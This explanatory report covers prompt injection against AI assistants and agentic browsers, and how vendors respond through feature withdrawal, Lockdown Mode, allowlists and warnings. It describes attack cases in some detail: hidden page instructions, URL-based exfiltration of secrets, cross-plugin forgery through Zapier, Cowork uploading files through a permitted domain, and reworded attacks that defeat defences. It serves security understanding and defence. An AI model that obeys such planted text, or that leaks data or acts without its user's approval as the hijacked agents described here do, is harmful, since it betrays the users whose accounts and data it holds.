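# Feature withdrawal, safer defaults and user warnings as responses to prompt injection

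## What is prompt injection, and why do vendors limit products instead of fixing them?

Prompt injection is an attack that takes control of an AI assistant through text it reads. In the direct form, the person typing to the assistant tries to override its rules. In the indirect form, an outsider plants instructions in content that the assistant will later read for somebody else, such as a web page, email, calendar invitation or shared file, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. The indirect form, often just called "prompt injection", is the one that leads companies to restrict their products.

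The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, puts it first on its list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. No vendor can yet prevent it reliably. Many have responded by removing a feature, shipping it switched off, letting a company's administrators restrict it, or warning users about its risks. Whether such a step lowers the risk or only shifts it to someone else depends a good deal on how the attack works.

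### How a page takes control of an assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to end its answer with a poem about the sea. The user can't see the instruction, but the assistant receives the page's full text and ends its summary with a poem.

Pages much like this exist. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines for known phrasings, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. This count is a minimum, because the search would miss instructions worded differently. The most widespread instruction is a request for random numbers. Roughly 1,500 are meant to manipulate somebody's reputation, and about 4,000 are meant to protect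 a site's content from AI systems. When the researchers tested such pages on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

The assistant obeys the white line because an LLM application joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the assistant has fetched into one text. The model processes this text as a single run of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with SQL injection. Websites use SQL to query their databases, and for years attackers could type a fragment of it into a form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets a visitor's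 text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can label the fetched text as data, train the model to give it less weight, or run a detector over it. These measures reduce the chance that the model will obey instructions in that text, but none eliminates it.

An injected instruction that only makes an assistant write a poem does no damage. The risk is greater when the assistant is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send mail, fill in a form or click on a page. An agent works with its user's permissions, so a stranger who cannot open the user's mailbox can plant an instruction in a web page that makes the agent open it. Security specialists call such a program a "confused deputy" because it holds authority from one party and uses it for another. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C regards LLMs as "inherently confusable" and advises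 designers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack from the company's own testing. Atlas was OpenAI's agentic browser, with a built-in agent that could read pages and act in the user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI trained an AI attacker, by trial and reward, to find injections that worked on the agent. In one demonstration, the attacker placed an email containing an injection in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

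### The three conditions for data theft

Even if a model follows injected instructions, an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads content that an outsider can write, and has an outbound channel, meaning a route by which data can leave. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta".

An assistant that summarises an inbox handles both private data and untrusted content, since a mailbox holds confidential messages and accepts mail from anyone. The outbound channel is easier to overlook, because an agent can leak text not only by sending an email but also by opening a web address that contains the text, loading an image from the attacker's server or submitting a form. An agentic browser logged in to its user's accounts meets all three conditions in normal use.

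Removing any one of them prevents the theft even if the model obeys the planted instruction, which is the practical reason to limit a product. Ordinary software can enforce a deterministic restriction, such as blocking a web request, whatever the model decides. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode works on this principle. David C likewise wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email would have only that stranger's privileges.

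These limits restrict an email agent's ability to read and answer mail, which is why people buy one. The three conditions also cover only theft. The resignation letter required no secret and no route back to the attacker, only an untrusted email and the power to send mail. Even if a vendor closes every outbound channel to outsiders, its agent may still delete files or write to the wrong colleague.

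### Why a full repair is not on offer

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, as saying that OpenAI was "very thoughtfully researching and mitigating" the risk of prompt injection. By December the company was more candid, writing that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. OpenAI planned to find new attacks with its own automated attacker and retrain the agent against them before outsiders found the same attacks.

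David C had reached a similar view two weeks earlier in an NCSC post, reasoning from the structure of the models. He argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be, and that organisations should work on reducing its likelihood and impact. He warns buyers against any product whose maker promises to stop the attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he concludes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs", which comes closer than most official documents to recommending that a company leave a feature out.

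These are judgements about today's models, not proofs, and measured attack success rates have changed a lot since. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published these rates for its browser agent since August 2025. Each rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

| Published | What Anthropic tested | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
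| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome preview, 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| At the release of Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, up to 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, same scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reported the August 2025 figures and called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate". With Opus 4.5, Anthropic itself described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem" and a 1% rate as a meaningful risk. The July 2026 rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the technical report accompanying the model, and show results with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero in the last row, but the article noted that this result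 holds only in "auto mode", where one detector scans incoming content for planted instructions and another blocks dangerous outgoing actions.

The success rates in the table depend on the set of attacks as well as the model, so they don't form a single trend. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.5 but did far worse without safeguards, most likely because Anthropic had changed the test. The result of zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only if future attacks resemble the ones tested. Real attackers will try to make theirs different. They can also attack in bulk. If one planted email reaches a thousand agents, a success rate of 1% means about ten hijacked accounts.

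In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a coding test in which an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios, and in 18 when the detector for incoming instructions was switched on. For its browser test, Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test measures resistance to known attacks better than resistance to attacks developed against the new model.

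Gray Swan, a security-testing firm, built a benchmark with British and American government institutes and several model developers. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. In the September figures, which Anthropic published, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% and the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%. Most of the other companies' models scored between 24% and 53%. Opus 5 scored 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July, when the benchmark had fewer scenarios and attacks. As of late 2026, the best-defended products have low attack success rates and many others have high ones, but no product is guaranteed to be safe.

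### What happened when outsiders tested the browsers

Two groups tested commercial agentic browsers in 2026 without relying on the vendors' own scenarios. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven of them at the University of Washington in January and February. The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops a page from one site from reading a page from another, even when it embeds that page in a frame. An agent that sees everything on the screen can carry text between the two sites.

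In ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode, the researchers' test site stole content from another site embedded in it. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents the same access to embedded content, so a successful injection could lead to the same theft there. Brave's Leo, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI Mode kept embedded content away from the agent. The usual summary, four out of seven, therefore combines one demonstrated theft with three designs in which the model's resistance to injection is the main protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner assumed that injections sometimes succeed and did not measure how often.

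Kohlbrenner concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", the University of Washington reported. The university also said that Firefox's AI Mode, the least risky of the seven, could do the least, and that nobody has a clear way to remove the problem while keeping the capabilities. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the study.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported a higher count. Its *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes successful hijackings of all five browsers it names: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge with Copilot. The hijackings led to stolen mail, account takeovers and, in some cases, control of the user's computer. Edge had looked comparatively safe in the Washington study, which suggests that buyers can infer little about other boundaries from a good result at one. Zenity's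 demonstrations establish that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. They don't contradict Anthropic's zero, because Zenity had reported its Claude findings by January 2026, months before Opus 5 came out, and the zero applies to one set of attacks with auto mode on.

Vendors have not settled on what counts as a fix. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Anthropic classed the reports about Claude as "informative" and OpenAI acknowledged those about Atlas, but both sets of findings remained unpatched in August 2026. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that some vendors issued patches while others described the behaviour as intended, and that OpenAI was about to shut Atlas down. Perplexity put a hard block on its agent's access to files on the user's computer, but Zenity got around it twice. A deterministic restriction still applies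 when the model makes a mistake, but its programmers have to block every way around it.

### Four kinds of response

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's mail, and its vendor learns that a planted email can make the assistant forward confidential messages.

A repair leaves the feature as it is and makes attacks fail more often. The vendor retrains the model or adds detectors like those in Anthropic's auto mode. The user loses nothing and doesn't have to do anything, but the evidence so far suggests that some attacks will still get through.

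When a vendor withdraws an assistant's ability to send mail, it removes the feature for everyone and provides no setting to restore it. An attacker can no longer get the assistant to forward messages by email, but the assistant can't send legitimate replies either. It may still have other outbound channels.

Under a safer default, the assistant can send mail only after someone turns that ability on. Until then, users are as protected as if the vendor had withdrawn the feature. Turning it on brings back the original risk, but by the user's own choice. An administrator control works similarly, except that an organisation makes the choice for its members.

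A warning tells users that a message could hijack the assistant, but it doesn't change what the assistant can read or send. OpenAI, for example, recommended that people use Atlas logged out of their accounts whenever a task allowed it. Such advice makes an attack less likely or less harmful only for users who read it and change how they work. Other users face the same risk as before, although the vendor can now say it warned them.

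## How does switching off a capability stop an attack?

To steal data through an assistant, an attacker needs four things to happen in order: the assistant reads the planted text, it obeys the text, it accesses private data, and that data leaves the system. If any step fails, the theft fails. A vendor that switches off a capability is choosing which step to block. Some steps can be blocked more reliably than others, and blocking some takes more functionality away from the user.

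### From a planted instruction to a leaked key

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, ran the whole attack on their own computers. Their test agent automatically previewed any web page a user mentioned, as many chat assistants do, and added the page's title, description and body to the model's input. The researchers planted instructions in those parts of the page. When a user asked for a summary, the model read the instructions and used the agent's web-request tool to send a secret key to the researchers' server, by including the key in the web address it requested.

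In 480 runs, the agent contacted that server 423 times (88%). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, it never did. Users would rarely have noticed, because in 95% of the successful attacks the answer on the screen showed no sign of the attack. A filter that checked only the assistant's answers would have missed those attacks too.

The 88% figure is weak evidence about commercial products, since the agent ran on a small open model, with the key in plain view and hardly any protective instructions. But an attack on a large product follows the same steps, and a vendor can interrupt it at the same points. The vendor could let a mail assistant read messages only from people in the user's address book, which keeps out most planted text but makes the assistant useless for mail from strangers. It could retrain the model to obey planted instructions less often. Running a browser agent logged out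 of the user's accounts, as OpenAI recommended for Atlas, leaves little private data within the agent's reach. Blocking web requests and outgoing mail stops the data from leaving, even if all the earlier defenses have failed.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the chain into a rule for designers. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

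- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, for instance by deleting a file or paying a bill. Including this makes the rule broader than Willison's lethal trifecta, which helped inspire it. Unlike the trifecta, the rule covers OpenAI's resignation-letter demonstration, because the agent read strangers' mail, had access to the user's mailbox and could send messages.

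Meta gives the example of an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail, has access to the user's old mail and sends replies. A spam email contains an instruction to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. If Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, the spam never reaches the model. If it runs in a test environment without a real mailbox, the model may follow the instruction but has no real messages to collect. If it can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the attacker receives nothing.

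In the company's other examples, a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's personal details must ask before it books or pays. It may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, because an address it writes itself can carry data out. A research assistant may send requests to any site, but it works in an isolated browser with no logged-in accounts. An agent can also change its pair of properties partway through a session. It might browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided its ability to communicate is switched off at that moment and stays off.

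If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or some other reliable check. Meta concedes that a user may approve blindly, and says the rule does not address milder results of an injection, such as false information in an answer.

Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically". That is true only to the extent that ordinary software prevents the system from having the property it is meant to lack. Restricting input to trusted senders, for example, is weaker protection than it sounds, because an attacker who takes over a friend's account becomes a trusted sender.

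### Lowering the odds or closing the exit

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) trust limits in the software around a model more than training, firmer instructions or AI-based detectors. They describe these defences as heuristics without guarantees, whereas software limits can hold even when the model is vulnerable. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible" for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

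In one of their designs, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address. A planted calendar entry then can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the contents of the email.

Lan and colleagues compared several defences by running one attack 30 times against each. Without a defence, the agent leaked data in every run. A standing instruction never to follow text from web pages reduced the rate to 67%. Marking the web text as untrusted made no difference by itself, but the two measures together reduced the rate to 57%. The researchers then allowed the agent to contact only four domains (site names such as example.com). The model still tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and nothing got out. This was almost certain in advance,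 since the researchers' server was not on the list, but it shows that a restriction on the agent can protect data even when the model falls for the attack.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, reached a similar result with a simulated agent and a fake secret. They used older models, so the comparison between defences is worth more than the rates themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the researchers reworded the same request as a routine technical step, some versions worked every time, and an attacker who tried three wordings of one successful idea had about a 96% chance that at least one would work. The defences fared as follows:

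| Defence | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| SecAlign, a published training method | 32.5% |
| Separating instructions from web content in the model's input | 38.8% |
| Allowing only approved destinations | 0% |
| Splitting the agent so that the part reading the page never holds the secret | 0% |

A guard that searched outgoing text for the secret also failed, because the model could encode the secret in a form the guard didn't recognise. A check on the destination doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on what the message contains.

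When Rahman and Kim tried their attacks on ChatGPT itself, none of 48 valid trials leaked the secret, although OpenAI's model had leaked it when they ran it in their own agent. They couldn't tell why. OpenAI may have protections around the model that outsiders cannot see. If so, testing the model alone would exaggerate the risk to ordinary users.

Training has also improved since. Opus 5's score of 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark in July was down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, The Decoder reported. But a model's resistance can vary sharply with the setting. In Anthropic's February 2026 results, described by VentureBeat, an attack on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with added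 safeguards. Repetition clearly helped the attacker, but less than if each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, in which case 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. Presumably the model resists some attacks however often the attacker repeats them.

A vendor can also have a second AI model approve or refuse each outgoing request. That model reads text too, so an attacker can try to fool both. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which compares defences that sit outside the agent's model, concludes that researchers in the field have learned "that the gate must not be a model". It also found that most of these defences control an agent's actions well but deal poorly with exfiltration and side channels (indirect signals that can leak information).

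### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows what each approach can achieve. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that people use an assistant in a million sessions a month and that it can reach private data in all of them. The expected number of thefts is then:

sessions × share that read poisoned content × share of those in which the model obeys × share with an open outbound channel

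Suppose that the model reads poisoned content in 0.1% of a million sessions, that it follows the injected instructions in 10% of these, and that 90% of sessions have an open outbound channel. The model then reads poisoned content in 1,000 sessions and follows the instructions in 100, and 90 of those end in data theft.

| What changes | Calculation | Thefts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 × 0.1% × 10% × 90% | 90 |
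| Training halves the share in which the model obeys | 1,000,000 × 0.1% × 5% × 90% | 45 |
| The vendor closes the outbound channel everywhere | 1,000,000 × 0.1% × 10% × 0% | 0 |
| The vendor closes it, but users reopen it in 2% of sessions | 1,000,000 × 0.1% × 10% × 2% | 2 |

The gain from training lasts only as long as attackers don't find better wordings. If they do, and the model goes back to obeying in 10% of cases, the number of thefts returns to 90. Closing the channel keeps the number at zero even if the model obeys every time.

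Training can do much better than halve the rate, though. If it cut the share of attacks in which the model obeys from 10% to 0.1%, thefts would fall to about one a month, fewer than with a closed channel that users reopen in 2% of sessions. Anthropic's added safeguards achieved a larger cut for Opus 4.8 in the company's own browser test. So a restriction doesn't always prevent more thefts than training. The estimate for training assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, while the estimate for a restriction assumes that the programmers missed no other way out.

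The estimate of two thefts in the last row is probably too low. It assumes the reopened sessions are typical, but people reopen a channel because a task needs it, and a task that needs the live web is more likely to bring in text written by strangers. If these 20,000 sessions were ten times as likely to contain poisoned content, they would produce 20 thefts, which is still far below 90.

These totals count only thefts. In the row with zero, the model still obeys a planted instruction in 100 sessions.

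### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI built an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, around the last step of the chain. It introduced the mode on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and on 4 June began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it.

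OpenAI says Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" features that an attacker could use to get data out. Even opening a web page can leak data, because a hijacked model can put private text in the page's address. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages instead, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

OpenAI gives this explanation for browsing. The right-hand column below extends it to the other restrictions listed on OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page.

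| Feature | What changes | Outbound channel that closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT uses stored copies, so results may be old or missing | Page requests with private data in the address |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show images or fetch them from the web | The request that loads an image from an outside server |
| Deep research, which searches many sources for one report | Off | The web requests ChatGPT makes on its own during the research |
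| Agent mode | Off | Forms, messages and clicks on live websites |
| Network access in Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | Users cannot approve it for code that ChatGPT writes | Requests made by that code |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | The request that fetches a file from an outside server |
| Live app access and write actions, on personal and small-business accounts | Blocked where they conflict with the mode's protections | Queries to outside services, and posts or records that an outsider can see |

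Users can still upload files and images and generate images, but the personal finance and shopping-agent features stop working. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that, at the June launch, personal accounts could keep using connectors whose data OpenAI had already copied to its own systems, because searching that copy sends nothing to the outside service. The mode blocked connectors that query the service live. Turning on the mode also turns off ChatGPT's Developer Mode, and vice versa.

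Willison (2026) welcomed the design, including its use of controls that no AI model has to evaluate. He regards the outbound channel as by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data against a sufficiently determined attacker. OpenAI's own description supports this. Ordinary ChatGPT has sandboxing, monitoring and protections against leaks through web addresses, but the company reserves its strongest limits for people who ask for them and accept the loss of features. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, called the trade-off worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk.

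### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

Lockdown Mode protects the secrecy of what users put into a chat much better than the accuracy of the answers, because planted text still reaches the model. That text can be in a stored copy of a web page or in a file that the user uploads, and OpenAI says that it can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and make an answer wrong. For example, a hidden instruction could bias a comparison of two suppliers that an executive asks for, even with every outbound channel closed.

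Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has its own internet setting, which carries an "Elevated Risk" label and lets developers list the domains the agent may contact. If a company turns on Lockdown Mode, Codex still has whatever network access that setting allows.

Users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. On the web, they click a label beside the text box and then "Turn off for this chat". This makes sense for someone who needs a live search and has nothing confidential in the conversation. But these chats are the reopened sessions in the worked example, and they will tend to be the ones that bring in outside content. Lockdown Mode does not affect ChatGPT's memory, so an unprotected chat could also draw on details that ChatGPT remembers from protected ones.

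The largest exception is for managed workspaces, the kind of account OpenAI first launched Lockdown Mode for. The mode doesn't automatically disable apps there because some important work depends on them. Administrators decide which apps, and which actions within each app, Lockdown Mode users can have. OpenAI advises administrators to enable only what those users need and sorts the choices by how easily an attacker could extract data through them.

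| OpenAI's tier | Apps and actions |
|---|---|
| High risk, not recommended | Any read or write action in an untrusted app |
| High risk, not recommended | Write actions in a trusted app, if the administrator cannot confirm that an attacker can't see the result |
| Medium risk, use with caution | Write actions in a trusted app whose results only trusted people can see |
| Medium risk, use with caution | Read actions in a trusted app |
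| Medium risk, use with caution | Sources that an administrator has indexed in advance |

OpenAI's ranking has no low-risk tier. Even reading from an untrusted app counts as high risk. A search sends its terms to whoever runs the app, and a hijacked model can put private data in them. A trusted app can also leak data through no fault of the company behind it, for example if the agent writes a confidential figure into a support ticket that a customer can open. Reading from a trusted app leaves nothing for outsiders to see, and OpenAI ranks it as less risky than writing, but it can still supply private data that an attacker then sends out through another channel.

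An administrator who reviews apps one at a time could miss that combination. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests tracing the path from any untrusted input to the most serious effect the agent could cause, then looking for an independent boundary that would stop it. In its example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person must approve each reply before it is sent. The agent can still access the sensitive records, however, and might disclose them "through another permitted path". OpenAI calls the harm that remains possible with all controls in place the "effective blast radius", and recommends limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send.

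OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode stops every leak. It says risks remain from the apps that stay on, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. The last two warnings proved fair when the security firm Check Point found a weakness in another part of the app that let data out despite Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed the weakness on 18 September. It could do so with a patch because the fault lay in ordinary software, but nobody can yet patch a model's tendency to obey planted text.

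### When a permitted destination is the way out

Few agents can work with every outbound channel closed. A coding agent has to download software packages, and an office agent may need to reach a company's file storage. Vendors therefore often block everything except a list of approved domains. No attack succeeded under this restriction in either experiment, but the lists were short and the attacker's server was not on them.

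Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work with the files on a user's computer, launched in January 2026 with a list of permitted domains. By default, it could send web traffic only to those domains, so a hijacked agent couldn't simply send the user's files to an attacker's website. Within days, the security firm PromptArmor found a way around this. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that one of the permitted domains belonged to Anthropic's own service for developers, where customers can store files. A planted instruction could make the agent upload the user's files there, into the attacker's account.

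The software had enforced its list correctly, since the traffic went to an approved domain. Cowork's list limited which companies could receive the files, but it did not distinguish the user's account at an approved company from a stranger's, and the user's safety depended on which customer could open the files. The same problem arises with any large service that accepts content from the public, such as a file host, a code repository or a form builder. An administrator may have excellent reasons to trust the company that runs the service without having any reason to trust everyone with an account there.

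Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported that researchers had found the gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in October 2025, and that, according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic had meanwhile advised users to keep sensitive files away from the agent. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that, after the Cowork report, Anthropic was updating the virtual machine in which Cowork runs to restrict its access to files. Such a restriction interrupts the attack one step earlier by leaving a hijacked agent with less to steal, but it does not by itself close the route through the permitted domain.

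A stricter rule could check the account as well as the domain, and let the agent use Anthropic's service only with the user's own credentials. That would close this gap but not others that Lan and colleagues point to. An attacker may have broken into a site on the list, or a trusted site may have a page that forwards requests to an address elsewhere. Each domain removed from the list reduces these possibilities but also increases the number of legitimate tasks the agent can't do.

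Lan and colleagues propose, as future work, that agents track where their instructions came from. Software would label any text from the web as untrusted and carry the label over to every action the text influenced. It could then block a labelled outgoing request or ask the user about it, even if the destination was on the approved list. In Cowork's case, that would mean stopping an upload because a stranger's document had prompted it. The researchers did not test the idea, and the difficult part is following the label through the language model itself.

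## Which features have vendors withdrawn, and did the risk go with them?

Vendors have closed several AI products that researchers had shown how to hijack. OpenAI ended ChatGPT plugins in 2024 and the Atlas browser in August 2026, and Anthropic is due to start shutting down Claude Dispatch on 7 December 2026. In all three cases, the vendor offered most of the risky capability in another product. The withdrawals that removed a means of attack were much smaller, such as removing images from one chat window.

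Withdrawing a product is different from withdrawing a capability. When OpenAI closed Atlas, attacks on Atlas ended, but people could still get an agent from OpenAI that clicks through their logged-in accounts. When GitHub stopped its chat assistant from showing images, every attack that needed an image failed, however the attacker had worded it.

| What the vendor withdrew | When | Reason the vendor gave | What became of the capability |
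|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | March and April 2024 | Users and builders had adopted GPTs | Returned as GPT actions, connectors, apps and then "plugins" |
| ChatGPT Atlas | August 2026 | Moving browser work into ChatGPT | Moved to a desktop app and a Chrome extension |
| Claude Dispatch | From 7 December 2026 | No security reason on its help page | Partly moved to the cloud; similar features remain |
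| Images in GitHub Copilot Chat | August 2025 | A reported data leak | Removed from the chat |
| Live links in Microsoft 365 Copilot's diagrams | By September 2025 | A reported data leak | Removed from the diagrams |
| Memory in ChatGPT agent | July 2025, at launch | Possible data theft by prompt injection | Stayed on in ordinary ChatGPT |

### What OpenAI knew when it launched plugins

OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023, when ChatGPT could otherwise do little except produce text. Each plugin connected the chatbot to an outside service, so that it could search for flights on Expedia, shop through Instacart or, with Zapier, work in a user's mail and office applications. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's launch announcement, explained that users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation. ChatGPT then added a description of each one to the text the model read, and the model decided when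 to call it. A web page retrieved through one plugin went into the same text as the directions for using all the others.

OpenAI's own testers had already reported that, without safeguards, plugins could perform "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour and to justify a gradual release, starting with a small group from a waiting list.

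OpenAI also limited the two plugins it ran itself. The browsing plugin could request pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter ran programs without internet access. OpenAI wrote that read-only browsing reduced some risks without eliminating them, which was fair. Blocking forms kept the agent from buying things or posting messages through the browser, but it did little to prevent data theft because page requests could still send data out.

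Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins from other companies risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

### How a web page used one plugin to reach another

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, first noticed the problem with ChatGPT's Expedia plugin. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, text on the page made it start a flight search in the plugin without further input. The search wasted some time but did no damage. Rehberger then looked for a plugin with more authority and found Zapier's, which could read a user's email once granted access.

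Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the full attack. The victim opened the attacker's page through a browsing plugin such as WebPilot. Instructions on the page told ChatGPT to find the latest email, summarise it in 20 words, add the summary to a web address and open that address, and said it did not have to ask for permission. Opening the address sent the summary to the attacker. Rehberger called this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery". Both plugins worked as designed, with WebPilot opening pages and Zapier reading mail. The weakness came from letting the same hijacked model use both.

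Zapier responded quickly by adding an authenticated confirmation step. Rehberger explains that authentication matters because if a user could confirm just by following a link in the chat, an attacker could have ChatGPT follow it too. Zapier's users kept the whole feature with one extra step, but the change protected only Zapier's plugin. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to stop plugins from invoking one another by default, which would have protected all of them.

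OpenAI left it to developers to add a confirmation step, and announced that it would reject any plugin that did not ask for the user's confirmation before taking an action. To see whether the rule had any effect, Rehberger downloaded the descriptions of all 445 approved plugins and found 51 that used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act in an account at another. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that Rehberger sampled a few of these, found more plugins that a web page could control, and concluded that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing its rule. The sample was small and Rehberger picked it, so it can't show how common the problem was across the store.

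### The removal of "Chat with Code"

The vulnerable plugins included "Chat with Code", which worked in a user's account on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Rehberger built a web page that made the plugin switch all of a visitor's private repositories (code collections) to public. Other versions of the page could steal private code or create new repositories. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months and received little response. Some plugin developers did not answer their email.

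A ChatGPT user reported on Reddit that the chatbot had posted an issue on GitHub by itself, apparently with no attacker involved. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A few hours later, OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin because it had failed to ask for confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*.

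Withdrawing the plugin made the people who had installed it safer, but it also took away a tool for working on their code by conversation. Other plugins remained open to the same attack, and anyone who combined one of them with a browsing plugin was as exposed as before. Rehberger also pointed out that strictly enforcing OpenAI's rule would have left a gap, because the rule concerned actions and a hijacked ChatGPT could do harm just by reading. It could fetch private data through one plugin and send it out through one of several other routes in ChatGPT.

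### Why OpenAI closed the plugin store

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Builders could add "actions" that call outside services, much as plugins did. Plugins still worked, but an OpenAI employee hinted that they would eventually become GPT actions, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023).

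OpenAI stopped users from installing plugins or starting new conversations with them on 19 March 2024, and ended existing plugin conversations on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. In a message to users quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI attributed the closure to "the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders" and did not present it as a security fix.

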